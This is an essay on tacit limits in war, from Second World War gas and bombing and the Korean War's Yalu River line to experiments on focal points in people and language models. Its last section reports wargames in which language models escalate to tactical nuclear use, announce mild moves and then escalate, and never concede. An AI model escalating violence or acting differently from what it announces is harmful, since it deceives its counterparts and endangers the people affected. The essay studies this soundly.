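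A German staff paper of 22 September proposed using mistaken identity as an excuse. Captains would be allowed to sink darkened ships in areas where only British vessels sailed, provided they wrote in their logs that they had mistaken the victim for a warship. Dönitz later testified that the navy never forwarded the paper.

British submarines made mistakes of a different kind. On 10 September 1939 the *Triton* torpedoed another British submarine, the *Oxley*. In December the *Salmon* found the German liner *Bremen* at 2,000 yards, surfaced, and ordered it to stop, as the rules required. A German aircraft then chased the submarine off. The *Bremen* was serving as a troopship, so the *Salmon* could lawfully have sunk it. The *Salmon*'s captain reported that his superiors had specifically stressed the law to submarine commanders at the start of the war.

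### Culture, focal points or fear

Legro explains all this by military culture, meaning a service's shared beliefs about the right way to fight. A service that favours a weapon tends to treat an enemy's accidental use of it as a deliberate attack and press for a reply, while a service that dislikes the weapon plays the accident down. The RAF had taught since the First World War that bombing could break an enemy's will, whereas the Luftwaffe mainly prepared to support armies. Neither the British nor the German army liked gas, which slowed movement on the battlefield and involved civilian chemists in soldiers' work.

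He tested this idea against three others. Friction is the view that chance and confusion produce accidents everywhere. In the security dilemma, each side escalates because it fears that the other is about to. Standard organisation theory predicts that all armed forces will push for escalation once a war has begun. Culture matched the outcome in all seven episodes, organisation theory in three, and friction and the security dilemma in two each.

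The perfect score is somewhat suspect because Legro knew the outcomes when he described the cultures, and it is easier to see what a service believed once one knows what it did. The historian Williamson Murray, whom Legro cites, thought that the Luftwaffe did emphasize strategic bombing. If Murray is right, the German case no longer fits so neatly. A reviewer quoted by the publisher of Legro's book noted that it leaves open where military preferences come from. Fear of retaliation could be one source.

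Legro does not test Schelling's account, but his cases allow a rough comparison. The limit that lasted, the one on gas, was the simplest, as Schelling would expect. The submarine rules required a captain to surface, stop a ship and look after its passengers while he was exposed to attack. The bombing rule required airmen, often at night, to tell a factory from the houses around it. Legal detail did not make up for this complexity, since the submarine rules were the most elaborate of the three and failed first.

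Focal points are less able to explain why similar breaches drew different reactions. Germany ignored the bombs on Mönchengladbach, while Britain answered the bombs on London at once. Culture can explain the difference, but so can the targets and the military situation. A capital is a more conspicuous target than an industrial town. Germany was also winning in May 1940 and its air force was busy in France, while Britain in August had lost its main ally and had few other ways of hitting Germany.

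Deterrence is a good explanation for the limit on gas but a poor one for the limit on bombing. In early May 1940 Churchill opposed unrestricted bombing because Germany was stronger in the air, but he sent bombers to Berlin in August, when Germany was still stronger.

The three explanations probably answer different questions. Fear and simplicity help explain why and where a limit forms, while culture affects how a government responds when someone crosses it. But three limits in one war between the same two countries cannot prove this. Bari shows that a limit can survive an accident, but even many such cases could not be used to estimate how often accidents destroy limits, because historians write about the breaches that mattered, and many stray bombs and small leaks were never recorded.

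### The Yalu

The two sides in the Korean War began without an agreement on limits. North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950, and the United States led a United Nations force in the South's defence. American airmen learned their limits from orders, some only days old.

The first limit lasted less than a week. President Truman had confined air attacks to targets south of the 38th parallel, the line of latitude that divided the two Koreas. On 29 June the American commander, General Douglas MacArthur, deliberately went beyond this limit by approving strikes on airfields north of the parallel, and bombers hit the North Korean capital, Pyongyang, that day. *Within Limits*, an official US Air Force history, recounts that Truman gave his own approval some hours later, before the news had reached Washington (Thompson and Nalty, 1996).

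The next limit, on attacks beyond Korea, held up far better. The rule that American aircraft must not enter Chinese or Soviet airspace stayed in force to the end of the war. It became a serious handicap in November 1950, as Chinese troops crossed the Yalu into North Korea. MacArthur ordered his bombers to destroy the "Korean end" of the bridges over the Yalu and, to keep them out of China, insisted that they fly along the river. TIME's *AIR WAR* reported at the time that this meant flying for about ten minutes just inside a border that ran down the middle of a river 2,500 feet wide.

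On 8 November, nine bombers attacked the bridges at Sinuiju and missed. Anti-aircraft fire had forced them above 18,000 feet, too high to hit the Korean half of a bridge. Navy aircraft later brought down one span there, but seven other bridges were still standing at the end of the month. Then the river froze, and troops could walk across.

The same raid broke a looser limit. That summer Washington had forbidden fire-bombing of North Korean cities and told the air force to keep civilian casualties low. While nine bombers aimed at the bridges on 8 November, another 70 dropped more than 500 tons of incendiaries on Sinuiju and destroyed about 60 per cent of it. The contrast fits Schelling's argument, because a river is a definite boundary while reducing civilian casualties is a matter of degree. But the two limits also differed in the risk of retaliation, since China and the Soviet Union could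 retaliate for bombs across the Yalu and by then North Korea could do very little about attacks on its own cities.

An order can also fail to reach the crew. Rashin, a North Korean port, lay within 20 miles of Soviet territory, so the State Department insisted that bombers attack it only in clear weather, when crews could see the target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, agreed. Nobody told the commander of the bombers, and on 12 August 1950 his crews bombed by radar through thick cloud and scattered their bombs on the edge of town. Washington then took Rashin off the target list. A year later, with Truman's permission, bombers waited for a clear day and put 97 percent of their bombs inside the rail yards.

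Human pilots also broke the rule on purpose. The faster Soviet-built MiG-15 fighters dived out of China, fired and fled home, and American pilots sometimes chased them across the Yalu. Some crossed the river to hunt for MiGs. HistoryNet describes four American fighters returning south from one such hunt when the American ace James Jabara mistook them for the enemy and attacked one, whose pilot had to eject into the sea. The air force tried to keep the affair quiet, partly to hide how often its pilots broke the rule. The limit that held was therefore narrower than the written order. American aircraft did not deliberately bomb the Chinese airfields, and both sides seem to have treated an occasional chase across the river as less than a breach.

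Military culture does not explain this limit well. The US Air Force emphasized strategic bombing, and General Earle Partridge, who commanded its fighters in Korea, wanted to attack the airfields the MiGs came from. MacArthur came to want to extend the war into China. By Legro's logic, such a force should have pushed its government to cross the line. But the government kept to the limit, and in April 1951 Truman dismissed MacArthur, who had publicly attacked his policy. The Joint Chiefs backed the President because a war with China would tie down forces they wanted for Europe. Allied governments also feared that the Soviet Union would intervene. Both concerns are calculations of deterrence, but the river explains why the limit lay exactly where it did.

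### Japan, Pusan and the Soviet pilots

The other side also kept limits. According to Schelling, besides American ships at sea, it spared American bases in Japan and all bombing targets in South Korea, above all the port of Pusan, through which the United Nations force drew its supplies. No document sets out these limits, so Chinese and Soviet commanders would have had to infer them from what the Americans were sparing in China.

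North Korean aircraft did attack South Korean airfields in the first days of the war, and they destroyed or damaged three American aircraft at Suwon on 28 June, before American fighters wiped out the North Korean air force. After that, it is hard to tell whether the communist side chose not to attack or was unable to, because the MiG-15 had a short range and American bombers kept the airfields in North Korea full of craters. Still, China eventually had as many as 1,000 jet fighters, and Thompson and Nalty think that Truman would almost certainly have struck its air bases if it had launched an air attack on United Nations forces. Both sides therefore had something to lose, as a tacit exchange of sanctuaries requires.

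One tacit limit in the Korean War concerned Soviet pilots, who flew many of the MiGs. *The Russians in MiG Alley*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that their regiments flew from Chinese airfields, and Smithsonian Magazine reports that their aircraft carried Chinese or North Korean markings. A less scholarly account, *October 6, 1951*, adds that MiG pilots had orders to stay north of a line from Pyongyang to Wonsan and never to fly over the sea, where American forces might capture a downed pilot.

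If the purpose was to fool Washington, it failed. American Russian-language specialists in Seoul listened to the Soviet pilots on the radio, as one of the specialists recalled in American Heritage. Yet the American government kept the Soviet secret and did not declassify the intelligence documents for about half a century, according to a Lawfare review of political scientist Austin Carson's *Secret Wars* (2018).

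Carson answers the puzzle, first in the article *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015), by arguing that secrecy helped both governments keep the war limited. An open battle between American and Soviet forces would have brought demands at home for a wider war. ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars*, in which other scholars discuss Carson's book, highlights another part of the argument, that by hiding an intervention, a government also signals to the enemy that it means to keep the intervention small.

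The United States may have kept quiet simply because announcing what the radio operators had heard would have told Moscow that they were listening. That could explain a few months of silence more easily than several decades. If Carson is right, a limit can survive repeated and deliberate violations as long as both governments can pretend not to see them. Pretending is harder when a drone comes down in a NATO country during the war in Ukraine and anyone nearby can photograph the wreckage.

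### Three mistaken attacks in six weeks

American aircraft attacked Chinese or Soviet territory by mistake three times between 27 August and 8 October 1950. First, two fighters strafed the airfield at An-tung, in China, after mistaking it for the one at Sinuiju, across the river. On 22 September, a bomber sent to Sinuiju at night hit the An-tung rail yard instead. Then two jets lost their way and strafed a Soviet air base near Vladivostok.

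After the first attack, China protested, and within days the United States told the UN Security Council that an American fighter might have strafed a Chinese airstrip by mistake. A newspaper report of the statement, Papers Past's *U.S. Admits Plane, By Mistake, May Have Strafed Chinese Airfield*, mentions one aircraft and gives a different date from the Air Force history, so the basic facts were uncertain at first. The American air commander warned his subordinates that Chinese intervention was a distinct possibility.

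China did intervene that autumn. The accidents probably worried Beijing, but the advance of an American army towards China's border is a much stronger explanation.

The attack on the Soviet base was the most dangerous of the three. *Case Studies of Actual and Alleged Overflights, 1930-1953* (George, 1955), a RAND study that was then top secret, reconstructs it. The base was well inside the Soviet Union and had about twenty fighters on the ground. The two American jets made three firing runs, and as far as George could establish, nobody shot back or chased them.

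The Soviet deputy foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, tried to hand over a protest the next day. An American diplomat in Moscow refused to take it, saying the aircraft were under United Nations command. American officials at first denied the attack. On 19 October, eleven days after the attack, the American delegate told the UN Secretary-General that two aircraft had made it by mistake, that disciplinary action was under way, and that his government would pay for the damage. The Soviet government never took up the offer. The air force reassigned the fighter group's commander and put the pilots before a court-martial, which acquitted them.

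Soviet radio broadcast the protest but did not follow it with commentary or threats. In April of the same year, Soviet fighters had shot down an American naval aircraft on a reconnaissance flight over the Baltic, which George judged to be deliberate policy. He thought the Soviet response in October was milder because the North Korean army was collapsing and the Soviet leadership did not want to be dragged into the war.

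George had no access to Soviet files, and one piece of his evidence is doubtful. He argued that the base had probably chosen not to fight, partly on the grounds that the jets had not come in low and radar should have detected them. But the Soviet note, printed in a newspaper in the Papers Past archive, describes a "hedge-hopping flight". If the note was right, the defenders may have been caught by surprise, which would explain why they did not fight back during the attack but not why Moscow showed restraint over the following weeks.

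In the repeated game, three accidents in six weeks would have suspended or ended the Yalu limit. The real limit survived because neither China nor the Soviet Union retaliated in kind. It probably helped that each attack looked like a mistake, because it was small and isolated and served no visible plan.

### The *Turkestan*

A similar episode in the Vietnam War nearly disappeared from the record. American pilots had orders not to attack Soviet ships in North Vietnamese harbours, even though the ships supplied the enemy. On 2 June 1967, American F-105 jets under anti-aircraft fire at the port of Cam Pha strafed the Soviet freighter *Turkestan*, and a crew member died. Moscow protested, and Washington denied responsibility.

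The pilots' gun cameras had filmed the attack, but Colonel Jack Broughton, a senior officer at their base in Thailand, destroyed the film to protect them. For more than two weeks, the American government therefore defended an account that some of its own officers knew was doubtful, before conceding that its aircraft had probably hit the ship. The Soviet Union did not retaliate, and its premier, Alexei Kosygin, met President Johnson in New Jersey before the end of June. A court-martial convicted Broughton over the film, but the air force later set aside the verdict.

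## Laboratory tests of whether machines and people find the same options salient

To keep to tacit limits, a machine that proposes targets or drafts plans would have to pick out the same lines as the commanders on both sides, such as the Yalu River, unless someone told it where those lines were. Economists have measured how well people settle on the same option without communicating, and computer scientists have since put some of the same questions to language models.

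### People matching people

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, turned Schelling's informal questionnaires into a proper experiment. People first pick any item they like from a set, then earn money for guessing what somebody else picked. Comparing those answers with the choices of people trying to match each other helps to distinguish a focal point from a merely popular item. Later researchers borrowed this method.

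*Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) reports experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham that used three instructions. Under "pick", a person chose from a short list. Under "guess", the person tried to name what a randomly assigned partner would choose. Under "coordinate", both partners knew they were trying to match. The experiment in each city used 14 questions.

The Dutch and English participants seemed to reason differently. When the options were Mannheim, Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon and Madrid, only 17% of the Dutch participants guessed Mannheim, but 44% chose it when they had to match. Mannheim is the only city on the list that isn't a capital, and "choose the odd one out" works for everybody who thinks of it. Economists call it team reasoning when a player looks for the rule that would serve both players if both followed it. The English participants had Calais,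 Berlin, Paris, Prague and Rome, and they mostly ignored Calais, the odd one out. Paris got 51% of their guesses and 61% of their choices when they were trying to match. That fits cognitive hierarchy theory, in which some players choose what appeals to them and others try to predict those choices.

Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024), in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, are less impressed with human skill. They gave students in San Diego three cards and paid them $5 if they chose the same card as a partner. When the cards named two obscure American presidents, James Buchanan and Franklin Pierce, and the Chinese city of Tianjin, 64% chose Tianjin. When the cards named Abraham Lincoln, George Washington and Shanghai, only 38% chose Shanghai, and the rest split almost evenly between the presidents. The students could see which card was different, since 92% of a separate group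 picked Shanghai when asked to find it. But when the names were famous, they looked for the most famous one, and no name was clearly more famous than the others. A war can also have several famous lines at once, such as a river, a parallel and the edge of a capital.

### Measuring agreement

These researchers score a group with the coordination index, which is the probability that two of its members, drawn at random, chose the same option. If n players choose among m options, and m₁ of them choose the first option, m₂ the second and so on, then

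CI = [m₁(m₁ − 1) + m₂(m₂ − 1) + …] / [n(n − 1)].

Suppose ten players split 6, 3 and 1 over three options. The index is the chance that two players picked at random chose the same option, here (6×5 + 3×2 + 1×0)/(10×9) = 36/90 = 0.4. Multiplying it by the number of options gives the normalised index, 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. Random choice scores about 1 however many options there are, and perfect agreement on five options scores 5.

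The index measures how closely a group's answers agree, but not which answer they agree on. If ten people all choose the river and ten machines all choose the bridge, each group has a perfect index of 1. The index for all twenty is 180/380, or 0.47, even though no person chose the same option as any machine.

### When one side gains slightly more

In the games so far, the players do not care where they meet as long as they meet. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) also tested games in which players had reason to prefer different matches. Two players each chose X or Y, and neither got any money unless they matched. In the simplest version, a match on either letter paid both players $5. In the others, a match on X paid one player $5 and the other a little more, and a match on Y reversed the amounts. The instruction sheets, which are in the article's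 *Web Appendix*, told both players that it was in their interest to match.

According to the summary in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020), 76% of players chose X when the payments were equal, which gives two random players a 64% chance of matching. That chance was 38% when the larger payment was $5.10, 46% when it was $6 and 47% when it was $10, all lower than the 50% they would get by tossing coins.

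The players failed to match in two ways. At $5.10, the players whom X favoured were less likely to choose it than their partners, as if each side were giving way to the other. At $6 and $10, most players on both sides chose the option that paid them more. In the $6 game, 33% of the players who would earn a dollar less by matching on X than on the other option chose X, compared with 61% of those who would earn a dollar more. Their chance of matching was therefore 0.33 × 0.61 + 0.67 × 0.39 = 0.46.

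Raising the stakes did not help players coordinate when their payments were unequal. Parravano and Poulsen (2015), in *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games*, ran a similar game in which 288 students in Norwich chose between A and B. With equal payments, the chance of a match was 75% for 50 pence, 72% for £5 and 96% for £15. When one player stood to get a fifth more than the other, the chance stayed at about 50% whatever the amount.

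This is a problem for tacit limits, because nearly every limit between enemies favours one of them. The Yalu limit protected Chinese airfields, and a ban on gas most disadvantages the side with the most gas. Enemies also have little reason to think as a team. Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, found that players think about what is best for the pair more readily when that option also pays them more equally. The Norwich result does not support the hope that the prospect of a much wider war would help enemies coordinate, though an experiment with a £15 prize may reveal little about war.

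The river in Schelling's puzzle also favoured one side, but it still worked as a dividing line. This was probably because a commander who disliked the river had no other obvious line to choose, whereas a player who dislikes X has exactly one alternative, which is easy to find. If that is right, the dangerous case is a war with two conspicuous lines, each favouring a different side.

Other experiments show that a cue can still influence people somewhat when their interests conflict. In one that Isoni and colleagues describe, two players had to divide £10, which they could claim only by pooling four aces. The aces were dealt at random, so they gave nobody a better claim to the money, yet a third of the players who held one ace asked for just £2.50. About half of them asked for £5. Players with three aces were mostly cautious too, and only 12% demanded the £7.50 that matched their share of the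 aces.

Isoni and colleagues also describe a matching game in which one outcome paid the first player 600 points and the second 200, and the other outcome reversed this. Pairs reached the first player's preferred outcome only 19% of the time when both players moved together. That share rose to 62% when the first player moved first, even though the second could not see the move, and to 96% when the first player could send a non-binding message. A government that favours a particular limit may do better to mention it than to trust the enemy to notice it.

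### From hand-written cues to language models

Computer scientists tried to build focal points into machines long before language models existed. In *Exploiting Focal Points Among Alternative Solutions*, Kraus, Rosenschein and Fenster (2000) reduced salience to properties that a program could check, such as whether an object was the only one with or without some feature, lay at the centre of an arrangement, or was the largest or smallest of its kind. Two programs with the same checks could then choose the same object without exchanging messages. In *Using Focal Point Learning to Improve Human–Machine Tacit Coordination*, Zuckerman, Kraus and Rosenschein (2011) combined focal points with machine learning so that a program could better predict a human partner's choice.

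Such programs rely on a person to choose the relevant features in advance. A program that represents colour and size can pick out the one red ball, but it cannot pick out Saturday as the evening when people in Nottingham go out. Language models are at least trained on text that describes what people do on Saturday nights.

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models on the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions. Their main analysis covers seven models whose weights anyone can download: three versions of Meta's Llama, two of Alibaba's Qwen, and the small and large versions of OpenAI's GPT-oss. Each model answered every question 90 times, with the options in three random orders. The table gives the average normalised index for people and for two of the model families.

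| Instruction | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

On these numbers, the models match or beat people almost everywhere. They do less well when models from different families have to match one another. Aharon and colleagues found that such a mixed group did about as well as people in Amsterdam but clearly worse in Nottingham under "guess" and "coordinate". They write that people also beat models from a single family there, although their own averages put Llama ahead.

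Nobody is trying to match anyone else under the "pick" instruction, so the models' high scores there only mean that each model keeps giving the same answer. People's answers vary when they pick for themselves and converge when they need to match. Their score rises by 0.73 from "pick" to "coordinate" in Amsterdam and by 0.98 in Nottingham, while Llama's rises by 0.22 and 0.29, and Qwen's by 0.15 in both. Much of what looks like coordination in the models is therefore repetition, which helps copies of one model match each other but is of doubtful use with anyone else.

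### Saturday night, Florida and a prime number

The questions the models did badly on show how their sense of salience differs from people's. One Nottingham list consisted of Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. People trying to match each other's answers overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two options.

Another list offered the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. People tended to choose 2000. Many of the models chose 1979, because it is the only prime number on the list. They behaved rather like Schelling's mathematicians, who choose the centre of gravity. In Nottingham, the large GPT-oss model also favoured options at the centre of a range, while people used a wider mix of cues.

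When the possible prizes were champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy and nothing, people converged on money and scored 4.33. The models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71, slightly less than the 2.8 they scored when they were only asked to pick a prize.

Setting GPT-oss to reason for longer before answering did not reliably improve its results and sometimes made them worse. In the logs, Aharon and colleagues found long, elaborate arguments that ended with the model choosing the first item on the list because its partner might do the same. The order was random, so the partner's list often began with a different item.

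They then tried adding instructions. Neither telling a model to choose the option least like the others nor giving it a list of the four properties from Kraus, Rosenschein and Fenster had much effect overall. A cultural prompt did work. In it, the model was told that it was in Nottingham or came from there. Under "guess" and "coordinate", it was also told that its partner was a person from the same city. With this prompt, the models chose Saturday night nearly every time on the question about times of the week, and scored 4.74. Across all the questions, the mixed group of models did as well as or better than people in both cities.

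The culture prompt also failed in some cases. With high reasoning, GPT-oss sometimes chose 1978, the year Nottingham Forest won the English football league, instead of 2000, and chose red from a list of colours because it is the club's colour. Most people in Nottingham were not thinking about the club.

Given a list of Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people mostly chose Florida and the models mostly chose whichever option came first. The culture prompt did not help. The prompt to choose the option least like the others raised the models' score to 2.86, close to the human score of 2.88, but the models had converged on Ontario, the only Canadian province on the list. A model that chose Ontario would still have failed to match a person who chose Florida.

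### Whether people and models meet

The important measure for tacit limits is how often a person and a machine choose the same thing. Aharon and colleagues took samples of 50 answers from people, the large GPT-oss model, and the two combined. With the basic "coordinate" instruction, the combined sample scored lower than the human sample, by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham.

The Nottingham figure is worse than it looks. People scored 2.18 there, so the combined sample would have scored about 1.31. If it was half human and half model, then a quarter of the pairs in it were two people, a quarter were two answers from the model, and half were one of each. Write M for the model's score with itself and H for the score of a person paired with the model:

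1.31 = ¼ × 2.18 + ¼ × M + ½ × H.

Even scattered answers score about 1, so M can hardly have been much lower, which puts H at about 1.03 at most. A person and the model therefore matched about as often as they would have if one of them had chosen at random, or less often if the model's own answers matched each other more than chance would predict.

The basic instruction described the partner as another language model, so GPT-oss was not trying to match a person. The culture prompt corrects this, and it cut the loss to 0.09 in Amsterdam and 0.49 in Nottingham. Because the prompt changes both the partner and the place, it is hard to tell which change reduced the loss. Even with the prompt, people did better among themselves than with the model. Telling the model to choose the option least like the others raised the Nottingham loss to 1.04, as one would expect of a model that picks Ontario.

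These results come from a few dozen lists of everyday things, and from models well behind the best of late 2026. Aharon and colleagues also ran GPT 5.4 and two of Google's Gemini models, but on a smaller scale. Newer models may no longer choose a prime number, but they may still not close the whole gap, because longer reasoning did not close it. The gap narrowed when someone told the model whose expectations mattered. In a war, a commander who understands the enemy can supply that political context in a sentence.

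### A bargaining game

Aharon and colleagues also used the Bargaining Table, a game in which the players' interests conflict. Two players each have a square on a nine-by-nine board scattered with disks of different values. Without communicating, each player assigns every disk to one player or the other. If they both assign a disk to the same player, that player gets its value; otherwise, both lose a fifth of its value.

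One board had five disks, worth 12 points in total. If each player had claimed only the disks nearer to them, both would have earned 6 points. If both had claimed every disk, each would have lost 2.4 points. Distance is the salient cue here, as the river was in Schelling's puzzle.

The large GPT-oss model played much like a program that gives each disk to the nearer player. It played against recorded moves from an earlier study of 93 students. Over the whole set of games, the model earned 29.1 points as the first player and its human opponents earned 31.7. When students played each other, the first player earned 23.8 and the second earned 27.6. People earned an average of 32.0 points against the large model and 18.8 against the small one, which contested more of the disks. Longer reasoning again brought no improvement.

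This is the most encouraging result for anyone who wants machines to keep to tacit limits, because the model found a fair line when the players' interests conflicted and kept to it. Telling it to maximise its own payoff made little difference, and its average fell from 28.5 to 27.3. But a program that claimed every disk earned 37.5 against the same students, who ended up 11.1 points down. The students' moves were fixed in advance, so they could not punish the program as a real enemy could. Two such programs playing each other would have lost 20.8 points each.

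### Hostility and limits that nobody lists

None of these players wished the others harm. They risked only a small loss or going without a prize, and nobody had an incentive to fake a focal point and then exploit whoever trusted it. The points are worth nothing to models. Tests in which language models play the leaders of nuclear powers do include hostility, but they have their own problems.

The experiments also help the player a great deal by announcing that there is something to match and, in nearly all cases, listing the options. A tacit limit comes with no such list. Aharon and colleagues came closest to testing a choice without a list, in a task based on 65 real searches for missing hikers. A language model was given a map centred on the place where the search began and had to name the one point where the hiker was likely to be. Prompts about how lost people behave and which features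 draw them barely helped overall, and the best of them cut the average error by 11 metres. In the 36 cases where the hiker had turned up near a conspicuous feature, such as a trail junction or a shoreline, the same prompt cut the error from 2,580 metres to 2,410. But another model had selected those cases using the place where the hiker was found, which a search party would not know.

AI agents face the same difficulty in ordinary work. A user who asks an agent to free up space on a shared disk is unlikely to tell it not to delete colleagues' files. A fair test of whether an agent respects unstated limits would run the same task with and without the limit stated and compare how often the agent crosses it. Matching games cannot provide that comparison because an agent playing one always knows that someone else's expectations matter.

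In war, the evidence for an unstated limit is mostly that the enemy has not done certain things. Suppose that power stations would normally make up one in ten of the enemy's targets. If the enemy has made 20 strikes and hit no power stations, the probability of that happening by chance is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. After 45 such strikes, it is below 1%. Software can keep repeating this calculation for longer than a staff officer can.

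It is hard to know which category to test. A program that checked 50 overlapping categories of that size would find about six of them untouched after 20 strikes by luck alone. Even when the enemy is holding back, the same untouched targets may fit several descriptions, such as power stations, buildings beside a river or sites with foreign engineers. Choosing between them takes the same kind of judgement as choosing between Florida and Ontario. If the actual limit was on power stations, a machine that settled on "buildings beside a river" could appear to keep to the limit for months and then attack a power station in the hills.

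## Nuclear crises played out by language models

The firebreak between conventional and nuclear weapons should be the easiest tacit limit for a language model to identify, because eighty years of writing about nuclear strategy describe it. The model doesn't have to infer it from a pattern of spared targets. A harder test is whether the model keeps to this limit while playing the leader of a losing country.

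In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models run invented nations in a wargame and scored how far they escalated. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in some cases they used nuclear weapons. The team's policy brief, Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks LLMs Military Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), adds that the worst of the five was the only one not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its training. The same year, in *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues compared language models with 107 national security experts in a wargame of a crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted with details of the scenario. These models are long out of date, but the comparison is still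 useful because the 2026 tests of language models in nuclear crises don't include human experts.

### Payne's tournament

The best known of those tests is a tournament run by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he set OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against one another as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One country had better technology, 1,944 warheads and 16 army divisions, while its rival had 347 warheads and 140 divisions.

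On each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention, and then chose an action that did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

The models chose from a ladder of 30 options. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one was a return to the positions held before the crisis. Eleven ranged from a diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war. The ten nuclear options began with an announcement that nuclear weapons were "under consideration" and ended with an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne gave every option a number for scoring, but the models saw only written descriptions. The side that made the more escalatory move gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and a lead of five points won the game.

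### The firebreak the models kept

The table shows the share of games in which each model reached or exceeded a given level. Each model has 14 results because a game against its own copy counts once for each side.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat against cities | Full strategic war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
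| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% (both by accident) |

At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games, or 95%, and news coverage repeated this figure widely. Both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95% of games too, so the two results are easy to confuse. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) reports both.

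The figure for tactical use is somewhat inflated. The ladder places threats against cities above actual strikes on the battlefield, so the figure counts a model that only made such a threat as having used nuclear weapons. Payne mentions three occasions on which a state made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so the effect is probably small. A more important limitation is that the figure counts games, not moves. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, points out that even the most aggressive model chose options at or above this level on at most 11% of its moves. If both sides do so 11% of the time, about 98% of 16-turn games will contain at least one such move. Tactical use in 95% of games therefore does not mean that the models chose nuclear weapons at every opportunity.

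Still, most games went from conventional to nuclear war, a step no government has taken since 1945. Payne reports that all three models treated this step as different in kind, but also discussed tactical nuclear weapons as an ordinary means of pressure. These findings are hard to reconcile unless the models described the limit without giving it much weight. In one game Claude wrote of shocking its opponent "before nuclear thresholds are crossed", and in others it crossed them itself. Gemini wrote that nuclear use "changes the strategic calculus but does not end it".

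The models did respect a higher limit, the one between nuclear strikes on the battlefield and the destruction of cities. Only three games ended in full strategic war, and a model chose it only once. Gemini did so on the fourth turn of a scenario in which it was told that the enemy was about to strike first. Claude repeatedly threatened cities but never chose to attack them.

So the models seem to have had a firebreak between tactical and strategic nuclear war, not the human one between conventional and nuclear weapons. Schelling doubted that enemies who had begun to use nuclear weapons could find another stopping place. The models may have found one because their list of options made strategic nuclear war a separate choice at the very top, with a description that mentioned population centres. Real enemies who had just exchanged tactical strikes would have no shared list defining the next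 step up.

### Restraint without concessions

No model ever chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. Losing models fought either harder or less hard. The mildest move any model made was a return to the starting positions, which accounted for 6.9% of choices.

Payne finds this "somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give in. The game's rules are at least part of the explanation. A game could end in a knockout, a surrender, mutual destruction or a decision on points, but not in a settlement that left both sides better off. A small concession therefore gave up ground and got nothing in return. In a real crisis it might secure an agreement, as the removal of missiles from Cuba did in 1962.

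Two copies of GPT-5.2 came closest to keeping a tacit limit. Their game, about the loyalty of wavering allies, lasted the full 40 turns, and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, although one was slowly losing territory. This is weak evidence that they were bargaining, because identical models can match each other through repetition alone. When GPT-5.2 showed similar restraint against the other two models in games without a deadline, it lost all four. Its opponents learned that it would act as it announced and that the actions it announced were rarely dangerous, so they escalated past it. This fits the theory of repeated games, which predicts that a limit lasts only if crossing it brings a penalty, since GPT-5.2 imposed almost none.

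Nuclear moves usually did not restrain opponents, who de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level moves and 18% of moves at or above the level of tactical use.

### Deadlines

Twelve of the games had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. The other nine had no deadline and could run to 40 turns. The deadline changed GPT-5.2's behavior more than that of either rival. Without a deadline, its median highest move was to deploy tactical nuclear weapons near the front. With one, the median was between a threat against cities and a final warning before a strategic strike. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of six games without a deadline and in all eight with one. Against the other models, it won none of its four games without a deadline and six of eight with one, while Claude won all six of its games without a deadline and two of six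 with one.

In one game, the two sides competed for mineral deposits, and whoever held more territory after turn 15 would get everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It wrote that "there is no future turn to recover" and that it would certainly lose without using nuclear weapons. It then launched a tactical nuclear strike and won.

For GPT-5.2 at least, being told that defeat at the deadline would be total may have mattered more than the game ending. A simple explanation from repeated games is that players have no future left to protect on the last turn. But the games without a deadline also had a last turn, which the models knew was turn 40, and the two copies of GPT-5.2 reached it without escalating, though Claude, in a different game, used turn 40 to threaten the enemy's cities after announcing something much milder.

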